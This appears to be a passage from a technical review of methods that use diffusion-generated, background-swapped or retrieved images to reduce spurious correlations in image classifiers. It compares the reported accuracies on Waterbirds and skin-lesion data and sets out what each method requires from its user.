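Guided adversarial prompts have had an outside test too, on ordinary data. *UtilGen* (2025), which introduces a rival method, compares several diffusion methods on eight datasets. Each method generated five times as many images as the real training set, and a ResNet-50 trained on both. These are the average accuracies:

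- 34.7% with real photographs only;
- 49.6% with images from unmodified Stable Diffusion;
- 54.1% with GIF, which varies its images without feedback from the classifier;
- 54.2% with guided adversarial prompts;
- 58.7% with DataDream, which fine-tunes the generator on 16 real photographs per class.

Classifier feedback helped no more than GIF's undirected variety. The comparison doesn't include plain augmentation or a skewed training set, so it is only weak evidence about background editing.

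No study appears to have compared diffusion edits, background swapping, RandAugment and retrieved photographs on Waterbirds using the same training recipe. The closest is the ConBias comparison, where pasted birds gave the best results.

### Retrieving real photographs instead

The missing photographs may already exist in the huge collection of captioned pictures that a text-to-image model was trained on, so one can search that collection instead of generating new pictures. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its training collection, LAION-2B.

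They searched in two ways, for pictures whose captions contain the class name and for pictures and captions with CLIP vectors close to it, and used whichever worked better on validation images. They kept the 30% of pictures that best fitted each class according to CLIP and filtered the generated images the same way. Then they fine-tuned a CLIP model on either the retrieved pictures or the generated ones.

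In classifying aircraft, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, and the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. Retrieved photographs matched or beat generated images on all five tasks (ImageNet, textures, aircraft, cars and flowers), even when there were far more generated images. On ImageNet, generated images sometimes lowered accuracy. Geng and colleagues blame both artifacts such as blur and errors in the details that distinguish one class from another.

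Earlier work found exceptions to retrieval's advantage. When the real training set was the whole of ImageNet, adding generated images worked as well as adding retrieved ones. In medical imaging, a generator fine-tuned on real scans beat retrieval. Retrieval is also impossible when a developer keeps the training collection private.

None of the five tasks involves a spurious correlation, so the result doesn't automatically carry over. A search for "pelican" will mostly return pelicans near water, just as a generator mostly draws them there. A search for "duck on grass" might work well, since ducks often stand on grass in parks, but somebody has to know that ducks on grass are missing from the training data. Geng and colleagues think generation could help most with combinations the searched collection lacks.

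### Splitting the gain into parts

Several papers change one component at a time, which gives a rough estimate of how much each contributes to the gain. These contributions don't add up to the total gain, because some components can replace others.

When a classifier trains with ERM on real and generated images together, generating images of the missing combination gives about 7 points higher WGA than generating untargeted images. On the standard split, the difference was 6.9 points for ASPIRE and 7.0 for SAGE. More than a third of this difference only offsets the harm from untargeted images, which lowered WGA below that of ERM on real images alone.

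Separating the object from the background can replace knowledge of the background labels. Without minority images, AutoBackSwap reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy (WGA) whether it used the true background labels or only the class labels to choose new backgrounds. On the standard split, using the true background labels raised WGA from 93.0% to 93.8%.

A mask helps only if the object then appears on varied backgrounds. When Jin and colleagues blanked out everything but the bird, the classifier scored 31.0% on mismatched birds, and the interval included no gain. On the skin lesions, they also ran Stable Diffusion without a mask, from text alone and from a noised photograph. Neither version made the classifier less dependent on rulers.

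Realistic background pixels add little, about 2 points in AutoBackSwap's infilling tests. Geng and colleagues' aircraft and the real birds pasted by ConBias suggest that realism matters more in the object, though ConBias may also benefit from pasting because Waterbirds was made the same way.

**The number of new images** matters less than what they show and how training uses them. Jin and colleagues needed 2,500 generated images to match 100 real photographs of mismatched birds, and doubling that number added little. About 60% of the waterbirds ended up on land and 37% of the landbirds on water, so if the edits were spread evenly across the training set, roughly 42% of them filled a missing group. At that rate, it took about ten useful generated images to match one real photograph. One likely reason is that a real photograph adds a new bird, while an edit reuses a bird from the training set.

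The training objective accounts for most of the gain on the standard split. DFR gains 18 points over ERM with no new images. In the SAGE ablations, refitting the last layer on generated images gained 15.4 points, while adding generated images to ordinary training gained only 4.3.

The balance reverses when the training set has no minority images, because reweighting then fails and the gain has to come from new images. A diffusion model has the best chance of being useful in this setting, but AutoBackSwap also does nearly as well here as it does on the standard split.

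### What each method must be told

The methods also differ in what the user has to know or collect first. The last column shows whether a method can, in principle, generate images for a group that has none in the training set.

| Method | What the user must supply | Can it fill an empty group? |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Background labels for training and validation images | No |
| DFR | Background labels for validation images | No |
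| DA-Fusion | Class labels | Not by design |
| ALIA | The kind of object, and edit settings chosen by eye | Yes, if another class shows the scene |
| ASPIRE | Group labels, to set the number of images | Yes, if captions mention the feature |
| SAGE | Class names | No |
| DDB | The kind of object, and group labels for validation images | Yes |
| GRSSL | The kind of object, a list of backgrounds, and group labels | Yes, if the list covers it |
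| Guided adversarial prompts | Object masks, and a description or about 100 unlabelled images of the target | Yes |
| MaskMedPaint | Object masks, and about 100 unlabelled images of the target | Yes |
| AutoBackSwap | Coarse masks for a few hundred images | Yes, with backgrounds from the training set |
| Retrieved photographs | Class names, and probably the missing combination | Untested |

GroupDRO, DFR and GRSSL can't be used when the spurious feature is unknown, because they need someone to label or name it. AutoBackSwap only needs the user to mark the object, which is usually obvious, and to assume that the misleading feature lies outside it. Roder and Schweighofer note that a general segmentation model such as SAM 3 could supply these object masks, though it may do poorly on industrial or scientific images.

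SAGE can also pick up features of the object, as it does with gender in CelebA, but only if some training images break the correlation.

Guided adversarial prompts and MaskMedPaint use unlabelled photographs of the target in place of the missing knowledge, which suits features that are hard to describe. On the skin lesions, MaskMedPaint added rulers to 39% of the benign images and removed them from 47% of the melanomas, with no instructions about rulers. This raised accuracy on the mismatched images from 14.6% to 34.4%. Blanking out everything but the lesion, a simpler method, did about as well on those images, at 38.5%, but it lowered accuracy on matching images from 93.0% to 67.1%, while MaskMedPaint lowered it to 74.6%. Jin and colleagues also found that 10 to 20 target images were too few, because the generator memorized them.

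Somebody must already have pictures from the place where the classifier will run in which the correlation is broken, unless a written description is enough, as it can be for Yeo and colleagues. A hospital about to use a classifier on its own scans may have such pictures, but a team training one for unknown future users doesn't.

The hardest case is an unknown feature of the object itself that appears in every training image of its class, such as white feathers on every waterbird. Background edits leave the feathers unchanged, SAGE has no rare cluster to enlarge, and ASPIRE can remove only what a caption mentions and an editor can erase. DDB might paint a bird of another colour, but it learns what a waterbird looks like from the same white birds. Someone has to notice the pattern first, and testing a classifier on edited photographs, as LANCE does, is one way to look for it.
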